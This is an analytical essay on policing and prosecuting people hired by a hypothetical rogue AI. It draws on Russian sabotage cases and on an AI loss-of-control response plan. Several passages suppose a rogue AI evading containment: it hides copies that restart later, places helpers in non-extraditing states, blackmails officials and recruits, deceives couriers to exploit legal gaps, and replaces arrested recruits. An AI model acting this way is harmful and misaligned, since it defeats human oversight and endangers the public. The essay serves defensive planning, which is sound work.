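The investigation of the incendiary parcels sent from Vilnius in July 2024 shows what cooperation between states can achieve. Three of the four parcels addressed to the United Kingdom and Poland caught fire, but the Polish authorities seized the fourth intact and could take the device apart. Investigators also found test packages that the group had sent to the United States and Canada, and two more in Amsterdam.

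Because the evidence was spread across so many countries, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom set up a joint investigation team. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, coordinated and paid for it. In such a team, investigators can share evidence directly, without sending a formal request each time. They can also attend searches and interviews in one another's countries, and may carry out some measures themselves if the host state agrees. The team must follow the law of the country it is working in, so a Lithuanian detective does not gain the power to arrest people in Germany by joining it.

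Prosecutors had charged 15 people by September 2025, according to Polskie Radio, and investigators had identified 22 suspects by March 2026, according to Eurojust's *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026). LRT (2025), the Lithuanian broadcaster, reported more than 30 searches in Lithuania, Poland, Latvia and Estonia. Police found explosives hidden in food cans, along with detonators. Latvia and Estonia were helping the joint investigation team but were not among its five members, so investigators depended on Latvian and Estonian authorities for the searches in those countries.

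Each suspect's fate has depended heavily on where he was. Five men went on trial in Vilnius on 17 April 2026 (Blackburn, 2026, *Trial of five men accused of sending exploding parcels for Russia starts*). Police had detained some of them in Lithuania and others abroad (Jauns.lv, *Lietuvā tiesās piecas personas par sprādzienbīstamiem sūtījumiem uz Lielbritāniju un Poliju*). Another five are on trial in Warsaw. All ten deny knowingly working for Russian intelligence (UA.News, *Lithuania and Poland try 10 suspects in GRU sabotage cases*).

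Five more suspects are wanted on international warrants. Investigators showed journalists a photograph of one of them, Aleksandr Kasjan, in Moscow beside a Russian flag. Police have identified him and may know which city he is in, but Russia would have to arrest him, and prosecutors say Russian military intelligence organised the crime.

Journalists can sometimes get answers from people whom police cannot question. The investigative outlet VSquare published an account from Andrei Baburov, a former Russian submariner whom Lithuania wants in the case. Baburov said an old navy colleague sent one of the packages to Riga by bus, but European law enforcement sources told VSquare that it came through a parcel locker. The colleague died in early 2025, and nobody can make Baburov come to Vilnius to explain the discrepancy under oath.

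Two other suspects went to countries that were neither in the EU nor obviously on Russia's side, with different results. Bosnian authorities detained Aleksandr Bezrukavyi, a Russian whom Detektor (2025) describes as wanted on suspicion of coordinating sabotage, as he tried to cross into Serbia without a passport. Poland and Russia both requested his extradition. According to Babel's summary of a *Gazeta Wyborcza* report, Russia portrayed him as a serious criminal. Bosnia handed him over to Poland about three months after his arrest, on 14 February 2025 according to DW. Russia then asked Poland to hand him over, and Bezrukavyi himself applied to go, but Poland refused, Polskie Radio reports.

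Yaroslav Mikhailov, the alleged handler, left Europe on false documents and reached Azerbaijan. UNITED24 Media, relaying the Washington Post, says that the authorities there were watching him but had not formally detained him. Poland wanted to try him for terrorism, with the support of Britain, Lithuania and Ukraine, while the heads of Russia's three main intelligence agencies had personally pressed Azerbaijan to return him to Russia. In July 2026 he was still believed to be hiding in Azerbaijan, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian bomb plot defendant says he was acting on Russian handler's orders* (2026). Azerbaijan has so far kept him from both sides by taking little action.

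A willing host state can act much faster than Bosnia did. In February 2026, somebody shot and badly wounded Vladimir Alexeyev, a Russian general, in Moscow. Russia had a suspect back from Dubai within two days, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia says man suspected of shooting top general has been detained* (2026). This is mostly Russia's account. The United Arab Emirates did not explain how it detained the man, and Ukraine denied Russia's claim that it had ordered the shooting. An alleged accomplice had escaped to Ukraine, where Russian police could not arrest her, just as Polish police could not arrest Kasjan in Moscow.

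A rogue AI would have some but not all of Russia's advantages. It could choose a courier with two passports, book his flight out in advance and send him to a country with no extradition treaty. But it would have no territory where he could hide and no intelligence chiefs to put pressure on Azerbaijan. A host state might therefore risk less by handing over someone an AI had hired than someone Russia had hired, although the AI could still try to bribe or blackmail the officials who decide.

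### Two suspects in Belarus

The railway case from November 2025 shows that identifying suspects quickly achieves little once they have left the country. Prosecutors say that on 15 November, two Ukrainians, Oleksandr K. and Yevhenii I., detonated an explosive under a freight train at Mika, on the line from Warsaw to Lublin. They are also accused of fixing metal parts to the rails at Gołąb, which ABC Color's *Polonia acusa a un ucraniano de colaborar con Rusia en sabotajes ferroviarios* (2026) describes as an attempt to derail a train with 475 passengers.

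The men left Poland on 16 November, according to Obozrevatel's *У Польщі судитимуть українця за допомогу російським диверсантам у підриві залізниці*. Prime Minister Donald Tusk publicly called the damage sabotage the next day. According to Infobae's *Polonia exigió a Bielorrusia la extradición de los dos ciudadanos ucranianos* (2025), a deputy interior minister said the authorities had identified those responsible within hours. But by then the two men were in Belarus, a close ally of Russia.

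Poland took the steps available to it. Prosecutors collected witness statements, phone data and video, and decided to charge the men, but could not formally charge them in person. They then asked a court to order the men's detention, which they needed before they could put the men on an international wanted list and request a red notice, according to TRT World's *Poland pursues Ukrainian railway sabotage suspects who fled to Belarus*. On 20 November, the foreign ministry announced that it had given Belarus's chief diplomat in Warsaw a note demanding the men's extradition. Almost a year later, both men were still at large despite Polish warrants, European Arrest Warrants and red notices for each of them.

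A European Arrest Warrant has no force in Belarus, and Belarus can ignore a red notice, but either could lead to an arrest if the two men travel to a more cooperative country such as Italy, where a border guard might otherwise have no reason to stop them. Poland also closed the last Russian consulate on its territory and sent thousands of soldiers to guard infrastructure, as RUSI reports. These measures did not depend on Belarus, but neither led to the men's arrest.

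In May 2025, a court in Lviv tried one of the two men in his absence and convicted him of sabotage. He was still free to travel, and both men entered Poland from Belarus that autumn.

Poland did catch a third man. Prosecutors say that in September 2025, Volodymyr B. drove Yevhenii I. to the area around Mika and Gołąb so that Yevhenii I. could choose places for the explosive, the metal parts and a video recorder. Police detained Volodymyr B. soon after the attacks, and prosecutors sent his case to a Warsaw court on 28 October 2026. He could be sentenced to life in prison. If the prosecution is right, he played a smaller part than the two men who fled, but the Polish police could still reach him.

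Belarus has its own reasons to protect people who work for Russia, and it would not necessarily protect someone hired by a rogue AI. But many neighbouring states get on badly enough to ignore each other's requests, so an AI could get similar results without an ally.

Where the person has to be also depends on the job. Someone hired to blow up a Polish railway line must be in Poland, so Polish police have a chance to arrest him before, during or just after the act. Someone who stores computers or holds money for the AI could do so almost anywhere. A rogue AI that plans ahead could place those jobs in countries that rarely cooperate with other countries, and the people doing them would also be the hardest for it to replace.

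### Arrests without the host state

The rule that only the host state can arrest someone has exceptions. One is citizen's arrest, though it still relies on the host state's law. Some European countries have also agreed by treaty to let a neighbour's officers chase a suspect over the border and hold him until local police arrive. International police missions and military occupation can put foreign officers in charge for longer, but they belong in the discussion of what happens when a state's own police stop working.

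Abduction is the real exception, because the host state doesn't consent. In May 1960, Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, near his home in Buenos Aires and secretly flew him to Israel. Argentina complained to the UN Security Council, which asked Israel to make appropriate reparation, and in August the two governments declared the matter closed. The Israeli courts held that the abduction did not prevent them from trying Eichmann, and Israel hanged him in 1962.

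So a state can sometimes break the rule and still get a valid conviction. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1992, in the case of a Mexican doctor abducted to the United States. In 1993, England's highest court instead held that judges may stop a prosecution if the authorities deliberately bypassed extradition to obtain the defendant.

Even where courts will try a defendant who was abducted abroad, abduction is a poor substitute for cooperation. The agents commit a crime in the host state, whose police can arrest them, and the two governments may then stop cooperating on other cases. Israel accepted these risks to capture one of the most wanted men in the world, but it is hard to imagine a government accepting them to capture someone who carried a parcel for $25. A government might accept them to capture the person who controls access to a rogue AI's computers, especially if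 the alternative were to attack the building that houses them.

### Whether cutting off the computers would be enough

People who write about losing control of an AI have mostly focused on the machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out one of the more detailed plans for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The plan is to first contain the AI by restricting the data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and electric power it needs to operate, and then remove it permanently before lifting the restrictions.

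The measures come in three classes of severity:

- Class 0 covers local steps, up to the level of a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down parts of a network or whole regions of a cloud service.
- Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which Gruetzemacher expects could affect billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care.

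Gruetzemacher's plan gives police no role and does not discuss arresting anyone. This is partly because he leaves out how to detect and verify an incident, which is where police might be most useful. He also lists earlier response plans from the research organisation RAND, the AI safety group Apollo and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. His descriptions of these plans mention emergency preparedness, coordination, governance and threat models but not police, though a line or two on each is too little to show that the plans leave police out.

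There is a decent argument for leaving police out. A rogue AI needs computers to think and to send instructions. If someone turns them off, the couriers stop receiving instructions and payments, so most will presumably quit. Switching off a server takes minutes, while Poland has spent a year trying to get two men back from Belarus. AISI ended the activity in its computer-security exercise by shutting down the runs, without needing any arrests.

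The argument works best when the AI runs on servers that a cooperative company controls, and when the people it hires can do nothing without it. The second condition may well fail. A man who already has his instructions and half his money can set a fire without hearing from the AI again. Someone else may be holding cash or cryptocurrency for the AI, or have a computer with a copy of it. Gruetzemacher notes that a rogue AI may control money or physical assets, and worries that it could hide copies of itself on people's devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts it when the restrictions ease. A hired person could do that job with less technical effort, by reading the news and plugging in the computer.

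Arresting a person hired by a rogue AI would be far less disruptive than shutting down a country's network. A police raid on one warehouse would fit easily into Class 0, and if the police found the only remaining copy of the AI there, nobody would need to consider Class 2. But it would be hard to know that it was the only copy, since a hired person may know of just one.

Better computer security could also make hired people more important to a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher builds on RAND research into designing systems around physical and mathematical limits that even a very capable AI could not get past. An AI facing such systems would have to rely more on methods that are likelier to fail or be detected, such as persuading people. In response, Gruetzemacher mainly proposes regulating dangerous technologies, such as equipment for engineering pathogens. Police could supplement that regulation by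 arresting people the AI persuades.

Borders can also block efforts to cut off the AI's computers, just as they can block an arrest. If the AI runs on machines in a building leased by a hired person, there may be no cloud provider to contact. A network operator or power company could disconnect the building, but the person might have a generator and a satellite link, and someone would eventually have to go in and take the machines. In most countries that means police with a warrant from a local court, so if the building were in Belarus, Poland would have to send another diplomatic note. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no single country could deal with a widely distributed AI without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

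## What arrest and detention stop, and what they reveal

Police in a country that is willing to act still need a lawful reason to arrest a hired person, but they don't need proof that he is guilty. They often arrest a suspect before anyone has looked at his phone. If they had to be certain first, they could rarely stop someone from setting a fire. But arresting people without certainty means police will sometimes lock up people who have done nothing wrong.

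### How much suspicion police need

In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets an officer arrest someone without a warrant if there are reasonable grounds for suspecting that the person has committed, is committing or is about to commit an offence. This is a fairly low bar. In a 1970 appeal, the judge Lord Devlin described suspicion as conjecture where proof is lacking.

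The officer must also have reasonable grounds for believing that the arrest is necessary. The Act lists the reasons that count, such as finding out the suspect's name, preventing injury or property damage, stopping the suspect from disappearing, and allowing a prompt and effective investigation. Suppose an officer stops a courier carrying a stolen parcel, and he shows her the job on his phone and gives an address that checks out. She may still suspect him, but she may not need to arrest him if he hands over the parcel and agrees to an interview. She probably does need to arrest him if she has good reason to think he will delete the client's messages on the way home.

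In the United States, police need probable cause to arrest someone. Neither the Fourth Amendment nor the relevant federal statutes define the term, according to Justia's *Probable Cause*, so the courts have had to. Under the typical definition, given in Wake Forest University's *Probable Cause To Arrest*, officers must know facts, from reasonably trustworthy information, that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that the person they are arresting has committed or is committing an offence. This requires more evidence than "reasonable suspicion", which lets police stop and question someone briefly but not arrest them.

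The American definition doesn't mention people who are about to commit an offence. That usually matters little, because attempting a crime or agreeing with someone to commit it is often a crime already. It could matter more with a rogue AI, because a federal conspiracy requires at least two people and the AI isn't a person.

An officer in either country can lawfully arrest an unwitting courier if the facts she has would also fit a courier who knew what he was doing. She can see the stolen parcel without knowing what he thought was in it.

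### How long police can hold someone without charge

The UK has longer limits for terrorism and for state threats, meaning spying, sabotage and similar acts for a foreign power:

| Type of arrest | Initial limit | Longest detention before charge | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (England and Wales) | 24 hours | 96 hours, for serious offences | A senior officer up to 36 hours, then a magistrates' court |
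| Terrorism | 48 hours | 14 days, or 28 under emergency regulations | A judge |
| State threats | 48 hours | 14 days, or 28 under emergency regulations | A judge |

Section 41 of the 1984 Act sets the ordinary 24-hour limit, which usually starts when the suspect reaches a police station, and section 44 sets the 96-hour maximum. For terrorism, the Terrorism Act 2000 allows 48 hours from the arrest, which a judge can extend under Schedule 8 to seven days and then to 14. The National Security Act 2023 sets the same limits for state threats. Police can't gain a fresh 48 hours by arresting someone under the ordinary power and then switching, because time already spent in detention counts.

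A judge may extend detention under either of the two later Acts only if it is necessary to obtain, preserve or analyse evidence, and only if the investigators are working diligently and quickly. Keeping the suspect away from the warehouse isn't one of the permitted reasons. Detention before charge therefore prevents him from acting, but only as a side effect of gathering evidence. To hold him longer, prosecutors must charge him and persuade a court to keep him in custody until trial. Even then he may not be harmless, because ICCT found several Russian operations that people had organised from inside prison, and an AI would need only a smuggled phone to reach a prisoner.

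Police may not be able to use the 14-day limits in a rogue AI case. The state-threats power covers "foreign power threat activity", and an AI acting for nobody is not a foreign power. Police who find a burnt warehouse and an anonymous account might reasonably suspect Russia and arrest the courier under the 2023 Act. But if they then learn from his phone that the handler was an AI with no state behind it, Schedule 6 to the Act requires them to release him unless they can hold him under another power.

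The terrorism power covers anyone "concerned in the commission, preparation or instigation of acts of terrorism", according to College of Policing guidance. But UK law defines terrorism partly by its aim of advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so the power might not cover someone who sets a fire to destroy evidence on an AI's orders. Police could then hold that person for at most 96 hours without charge.

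That is short enough that, given the "speed gap" RUSI describes, a courier could be released before an exchange abroad identifies who paid him.

In the United States, by contrast, a judge must promptly decide whether there was probable cause for an arrest made without a warrant. The US Supreme Court's *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991) normally allows 48 hours. TMCEC's *Cnty. of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (2023), a summary for Texas courts, points out that a hearing within 48 hours can still be too late if the suspect proves that the delay was unreasonable. If the judge finds probable cause, the suspect may stay in custody. Federal prosecutors generally have 30 days from the arrest to obtain an indictment, the formal charge for serious crimes.

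### Arresting early or waiting

Police who find a recruit before he acts can arrest him at once or watch him for a while. An early arrest can prevent the harm. In October 2025, Polish and Romanian authorities foiled a plan to send two incendiary parcels through Nova Poshta, a Ukrainian courier company, and detained one Ukrainian in Poland and two in Romania. According to ICCT, the parcels were allegedly meant to burn down the company's building in central Bucharest.

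The drawback is that police may have too little evidence to charge anyone. A man who has bought petrol and walked past a warehouse twice may have an innocent explanation. If police haven't charged him when the time limit on detention expires, they have to release him, possibly on bail, which means he must come back for more questions. If they release him outright, they can't re-arrest him for the same offence without a warrant unless they find new evidence, or analyse existing evidence in a way they couldn't reasonably have done before. He also now knows police suspect him, and he can tell the handler.

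Police who delay an arrest may learn what the plan is. ICCT describes how handlers often start a recruit on a simple task for very little money, then raise the pay and the seriousness of the work until he is setting fires or planting explosives. RUSI reports offers of a few dollars for graffiti and $400 for installing a camera. If police arrest him over the graffiti, they prevent whatever he would have done next, but they have only a minor offence to charge and a suspect who may know nothing about the later jobs. But waiting risks losing track of him before he plants a bomb.

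In October 2025, French police arrested four Russian men on suspicion of plotting to kill Vladimir Osechkin, a Russian dissident. The men had reportedly watched his home earlier that year. If police had known at the time, arresting the men immediately would have been safest for Osechkin, but watching a house is weak evidence of a murder plot.

Police can sometimes compromise by using a controlled delivery, in which they secretly replace the dangerous contents of a parcel and follow it to see who collects it. This does not work when the suspect already has petrol and a lighter at home.

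Police probably have less reason to delay an arrest when the handler is an AI. Detectives often follow a suspect to see whom he meets, but a courier who takes orders from an AI may never meet anyone important to the case. The useful evidence is mostly on his phone, which police can seize when they arrest him. While they wait, the AI could be instructing dozens of other people they don't know about. The main exception is a courier about to deliver something to the building where the AI's computers are, since following him could show police where to find them.

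### An illustration with five hired people

An arrest disrupts the plan less if the handler can replace the person arrested. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers, because nobody knows what share of such recruits police catch.

Suppose a plan needs five hired people, each with a different job, and each has a 30% chance of being arrested before finishing. If the arrests are independent, the probability that all five finish is 0.7^5, or about 17%.

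If the handler can replace each person once, a job fails only if police arrest both the original person and the replacement, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Each job therefore gets done with probability 0.91, and all five with probability 0.91^5, or about 62%, even though each person is as likely to be arrested as before.

Russian handlers look for replacements, at least after a failure. In one case ICCT describes, a recruit's arson attempt on a house failed, and the handlers then offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. In the Lithuanian arson case described earlier, they sent a second pair of men after the first failed. Recruiting can be very quick, and an AI could hold five recruiting conversations at once. Participants in RUSI's workshop who had posed as recruits on Telegram saw a list of tasks after providing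 only a passport copy or basic personal details, which nobody verified.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Most recruits in ICCT's dataset worked with others, and one broker's wallet paid three saboteurs, so police who catch one person may find the rest. Changing the assumptions changes the result a lot:

| Assumption | Chance that all five jobs get done |
|---|---|
| No replacements | 17% |
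| One replacement per job | 62% |
| One replacement per job, with a 60% chance of arrest for each replacement | 37% |
| One replacement per job, except for one person the handler can't replace | 48% |
| No replacements, and police catch either all five people or none | 70% |

In the 37% case, the first arrest in each job gives police something they can use against the replacement, such as the account that recruits people. If a single arrest led police to everyone else, including all the replacements, the plan would succeed only if police arrested nobody, and its chance of success would fall back to 17%.

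In the 70% case, dependence between arrests helps the plan. If all five people travel in one van and police have a 30% chance of stopping it, everyone gets through 70% of the time. In practice, five people in a van are probably easier to notice than one person on a bus, so the chance of stopping them would be higher than 30%.

A handler can also respond to an arrest by changing the plan. If an AI finds a way to do the work with three people instead of five, the chance of success without replacements doubles to 34%. It might also abandon the target and start again elsewhere. But replacing people takes time, which the calculation ignores, and a replacement is no use if the shipment he was supposed to steal has already left. The 30% may be too high, since police often identify people only after the damage is done.

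Arresting people before they finish the job could hurt a rogue AI more than it hurts Russia. RUSI's participants stressed that even failed sabotage can serve Russia's purposes, because it frightens people and uses up police time. An AI that needs computers delivered to a particular building gains very little if the courier is arrested on the way.

### What a detainee can give investigators

Police can learn a lot from what a detainee has with him, even if he refuses to answer questions. A courier in the parcel-bomb plot also carried explosives in cans disguised as tinned corn between Lithuania, Germany and Poland. Polish authorities say the GRU planned to attach the cans to drones for attacks, including during matches at the 2024 European football championship. Investigators who knew only about the burning parcels would have had little reason to look for drones.

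Police can also learn the purpose of an act from phones and computers. RUSI describes a case in which the perpetrator had written a social media post before the attack, presenting the damage as a sign of public anger at the municipality's support for Ukraine. Without the post, police might have taken the attack for ordinary vandalism. Messages and payment details can lead police to other recruits, as in the tracing cases described earlier.

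An arrest can also let police communicate with the handler, who may keep sending instructions to the detainee's phone. If the detainee cooperates, or if officers can lawfully write in his place, police may learn the next address or receive a payment from a wallet they didn't know about. This works only while the handler is unaware of the arrest. In state-threat cases, a senior officer may delay a detainee's call to a solicitor, and the message telling his family where he is, if she reasonably believes either would alert other suspects. The delay cannot last beyond the initial 48 hours.

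An AI handler might be easier to fool if it relies on photographs to check that a job is done, because police could stage them. But it could compare each reply with everything the courier had written before, ask for a video of the courier making a particular gesture, or send someone else to look. If it had other couriers, it could drop any of them after one late reply and lose very little. No known case shows whether the police or the AI would do better.

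In a human conspiracy, a cooperating suspect can often lead police to someone more important. A driver might name the man who hired him and agree to record their next conversation. Police can then arrest that man, who may name his own boss. This partly works in Russian sabotage cases. ICCT found that people who had fled the occupied parts of Ukraine often heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for the GRU. Such a recruit can give police a real name, although that contact is usually beyond their reach.

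A courier hired by an AI can lead police to an account, a wallet and perhaps other hired people, but not to a human boss. He may still know something more useful than a name, such as the location of a building where he delivered computers. Police may then be able to seize the machines and the AI's records, though this might not stop an AI that has a copy elsewhere.

It may also be harder to reward the courier for his help. Under US federal law, a court can go below a mandatory minimum sentence if the defendant has substantially assisted in investigating or prosecuting "another person who has committed an offense". Information that leads only to an AI doesn't obviously meet that condition. Prosecutors could avoid this by choosing a charge with no mandatory minimum, but they would have to think of it before making him an offer.

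### When suspicion falls on the wrong person

Much lawful gig work looks like preparation for a crime. RUSI counts photographing infrastructure and carrying cash or materials as sabotage if they form part of a hostile operation, but a police officer sees only the person with the camera. That person may be working for an insurer, a property website or an AI agent with an ordinary client, and on some platforms may not know which.

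A vague description could catch many more innocent people than recruits. Suppose 10,000 people in a city do photography errands, and ten of them are working for a rogue AI. If the description "photographs buildings for an anonymous client" fits nine of those ten and only 1% of the others, it picks out nine recruits and about 100 innocent workers. To have reasonable grounds for an arrest, police would need more specific evidence about the person, such as a payment from a wallet that had already paid an arsonist.

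Using nationality or poverty to narrow the list is tempting but risky. RUSI's participants noted that many of the people Poland detained on sabotage-related charges from 2023 to 2025 were Ukrainian. They saw this as a deliberate Russian strategy to exploit the presence of Ukrainian migrants and make Poles distrust them. RUSI warns that treating the incidents purely as the acts of individual Ukrainians could increase hostility towards Ukrainians and weaken support for Kyiv, which is one of the aims of the sabotage. It recommends guidance on how much evidence officials need before attributing an incident, so that they don't blame a nationality for what a foreign intelligence service arranged.

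Nationality is also a poor guide for detectives. RUSI reports that some security services initially expected recruits to be Russian speakers or migrants from former Soviet states, but then found teenagers recruited through gaming platforms and people linked to local criminals. ICCT has seen a growing number of Colombians among recruits. A rogue AI with no ties to any country could hire whoever police were least likely to stop, and police who relied on nationality could keep questioning the wrong people, such as Ukrainian delivery drivers.

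English law has several safeguards against such mistakes. An officer must be able to justify both her suspicion and the need for an arrest. Being a migrant or short of money is not evidence of an offence. A detainee can consult a solicitor, and if police want to hold him longer than their own powers allow, he can challenge them in court. If they release him under the ordinary power and decide not to prosecute, they must tell him so in writing.

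The safeguards are weaker in terrorism and state-threat cases. The judge may exclude the detainee and his lawyer from part of the hearing and let the authorities withhold some of their information. There are good reasons for this when an accomplice is still at large. But if the withheld information were a false tip that an AI had sent to implicate the detainee, he would never hear about it, even though he is the person best able to show that it was false.

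An arrest can be lawful even if the suspect is innocent. If the officer had reasonable grounds, the suspect generally has no claim for false imprisonment, no matter how much work he missed. The labour-hire platform may also have closed his account in the meantime. Other workers will hear about cases like his, and some may decide not to report a strange job, even though their reports could be the earliest warning police get.

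## What a hired person can be convicted of

Police can arrest a hired person on fairly little evidence, but to convict him prosecutors must prove both his act and his state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. The act will often be easier to prove, because police may already have camera footage, phone records and evidence of a payment, so the outcome of most trials would depend on what he knew.

Suppose a rogue AI wants to cut off an industrial estate by having someone burn the telecoms cabinet that serves it. It uses four people:

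- A man rents a van and leaves it in a car park, believing that a film crew needs it.
- A student collects a sealed parcel from a locker and puts it in the van. The client is paying him £300 for twenty minutes' work, so he suspects that the parcel is illegal and guesses that it contains drugs. It actually contains a firebomb.
- A woman drives the van to the cabinet because the AI has threatened her.
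- A man who has read the whole plan rides with her and sets off the firebomb.

No court appears to have decided a case like this, so the table applies existing rules to new facts. Most American criminal law is state law, so the right-hand column gives the usual position.

| Person | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Van renter | Not guilty of arson | Not guilty of arson |
| Student | Probably not guilty of helping with the arson | Probably not guilty, unless he was wilfully blind to it |
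| Driver | Guilty, unless she feared death or serious injury and had no safe way out | Much the same, but she usually has to prove it |
| Fire-setter | Guilty of arson | Guilty of arson |

### The person who lights the fire

The fire-setter could plainly be convicted of arson under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which applies to anyone who intentionally or recklessly damages someone else's property by fire without a lawful excuse. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Prosecutors don't have to show who gave him the idea, so it makes no difference that the handler was an AI. In the United States he would be guilty under state law and probably also under the federal arson statute, which covers property used in interstate commerce and carries a prison sentence of five to 20 years.

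The result changes if the AI lied to him. Say it told him the cabinet was disused and the telecoms company wanted to test a fire-resistant coating. If he honestly believed the company had agreed, he has a defence to ordinary arson under the 1971 Act, even if he was foolish to believe it. He would then be an innocent agent, and a court would look for the person who had used him.

Krook illustrates the rule with a sixteenth-century case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, even though his wife had given the child the apple, because she did not know it was poisoned. American federal law similarly treats anyone who wilfully causes another person to do a criminal act as if he had done it himself.

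Krook's other example is *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975). Leak forced his wife to have sex with Cogan, who was drunk and said he thought she consented. A jury convicted both men of rape offences. The Court of Appeal upheld Leak's conviction but cleared Cogan, because the jury had accepted that he believed she consented. (Even an unreasonable belief was a defence at the time, but it no longer is.) Krook mistakenly writes that prosecutors did not charge Cogan, but the case still supports his main point, that the organiser can be guilty when the person who performs the act is not.

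If the organiser is a rogue AI, there may be nobody to convict. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for cases where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. If the AI had hired a human recruiter who knew the cabinet was in use and repeated the lie about the coating, a court could convict the recruiter as the principal, which would close the gap.

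### What the student has to know

The student helped with the arson by delivering the firebomb, but in England he is an accessory only if he intended to assist or encourage the crime and knew the essential facts that made it one. He thought he was carrying drugs, so he did not intend to help anyone start a fire.

The student could be convicted without knowing every detail of the crime. In a 1978 case from Northern Ireland, *DPP v Maxwell*, a man guided a car to a pub, knowing that the people in it planned a violent attack but not what kind. They threw a bomb. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because a bombing was among the crimes he had in mind. If the student had concluded that the parcel held either drugs or a firebomb and delivered it anyway, his legal risk would be much greater.

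Krook also says that people who assist a crime are generally immune if it never takes place, unless they encouraged it. This was roughly the law when the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published the 2006 report he cites. Parliament then passed the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that someone will commit it, even if nobody does. The student still isn't guilty of this offence, because suspecting that the parcel is illegal isn't the same as believing that someone will commit arson.

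Prosecutors might instead argue that he deliberately avoided the truth. English courts may infer that a defendant knew something if he suspected it and chose not to ask because he did not want his suspicion confirmed. This is wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court gave a more exact test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about a deep fryer. A company had copied a competitor's fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he:

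1. believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

The court took the idea from criminal law, and federal courts now use the test in criminal cases too. The student meets neither condition if he only finds the pay odd and doesn't ask about it. He may well meet both if the parcel smells of petrol, the address is a telecoms cabinet and he tells the client to stop explaining the job.

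Even proving that a hired person knew about the crime may not be enough to convict them in the United States. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains that someone who aids a crime must generally intend for it to succeed. In 2014, federal prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs for illegal online pharmacies, after officials had repeatedly warned it about them. They dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, which made it hard to show that the company wanted them to break the law. A courier who makes one ordinary delivery at the usual rate could also argue that they didn't want the crime to succeed, but this would be less convincing from one paid £300 for a short trip.

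### Offences that require only suspicion

The student would be much easier to convict if the parcel had contained drugs, as he guessed, instead of a firebomb. This is true even of cannabis, because Parliament wrote the two offences differently. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 protects a courier who didn't know what he was carrying only if he neither suspected that it was a controlled drug nor had reason to.

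The law on money laundering is similar. Suppose the client also asks the student to accept £5,000 into his bank account, keep £250 and send on the rest as cryptocurrency. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence to possess or transfer criminal property, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Property is criminal if it comes from a crime and the person handling it knows or suspects that it does. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* (2006) that a person suspects something if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true, and that a vague feeling of unease is not enough.

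Prosecutors would not need to show that the student knew about the cabinet, the AI or the crime that produced the money. A message to a friend saying "this has to be stolen" would be strong evidence of what he believed. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the money came from crime, but they could ask the jury to infer this from how he handled it. For many people who move funds for a rogue AI, this could be the most realistic charge.

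It might not cover every case, though. If the AI stole the money by itself, the student's lawyer could argue that the money didn't come from a crime, because software can't commit one. Under the 2002 Act, it doesn't matter who carried out the original conduct, which helps the prosecution, but that conduct must still be an offence. A separate offence of helping "another person" to keep or control criminal property would be even harder to apply to someone helping an AI. The Act also doesn't apply if the AI earned the money lawfully.

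American prosecutors have a harder job because the main federal money-laundering offences require the defendant to know that the money came from crime. A prosecutor whose evidence shows only suspicion would have to prove wilful blindness.

### Threats, children and trafficking victims

The driver knew about the fire and helped, so she needs a defence. Duress excuses a person who commits a crime because of a threat, but English courts apply it narrowly. Under the House of Lords' decision in *R v Hasan* (2005), the defence is available only if she reasonably believed that someone would kill or seriously injure her, a close relative or someone she was responsible for, and if a sober person of reasonable firmness would also have given in. She loses the defence if she could safely have gone to the police, or if she chose to work with criminals when she should have realised they might threaten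 her.

A hired person who commits a crime because the AI threatened to publish her private messages has no defence of duress, however much she feared publication. In *R v Valderrama-Vega*, a 1985 drug-smuggling case, the Court of Appeal held that a threat to reveal a man's homosexuality was not enough by itself for duress. A judge could still give her a lighter sentence because of the threat. The rule matters because blackmail over private information is probably the easiest threat for an AI to make and carry out.

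If the AI instead threatened to have someone stab her brother, her defence might succeed, provided she had good reason to think the AI could arrange this. A threat on Monday about a job on Friday gives her four days to call the police, and *Hasan* makes the defence very difficult unless she expected the attack to follow her refusal almost immediately. It should not matter much that the threat came from software. English law also excuses some people who break the law to escape a danger, even when nobody created that danger to make them do so.

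In England, once the driver has some evidence of duress, the prosecution must disprove it. In American federal courts, she normally has to prove it on the balance of probabilities. The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that many states have partly adopted, allows the defence for somewhat less serious threats. It applies if a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted the threat of unlawful force, but it still does not cover threats to someone's reputation.

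A child under ten cannot be guilty of any crime in England, while many American states set no minimum age by statute. Older children can be guilty, although courts usually deal with them separately from adults. Cases involving children could well arise, since some of the recruits in ICCT's sabotage dataset were under 18.

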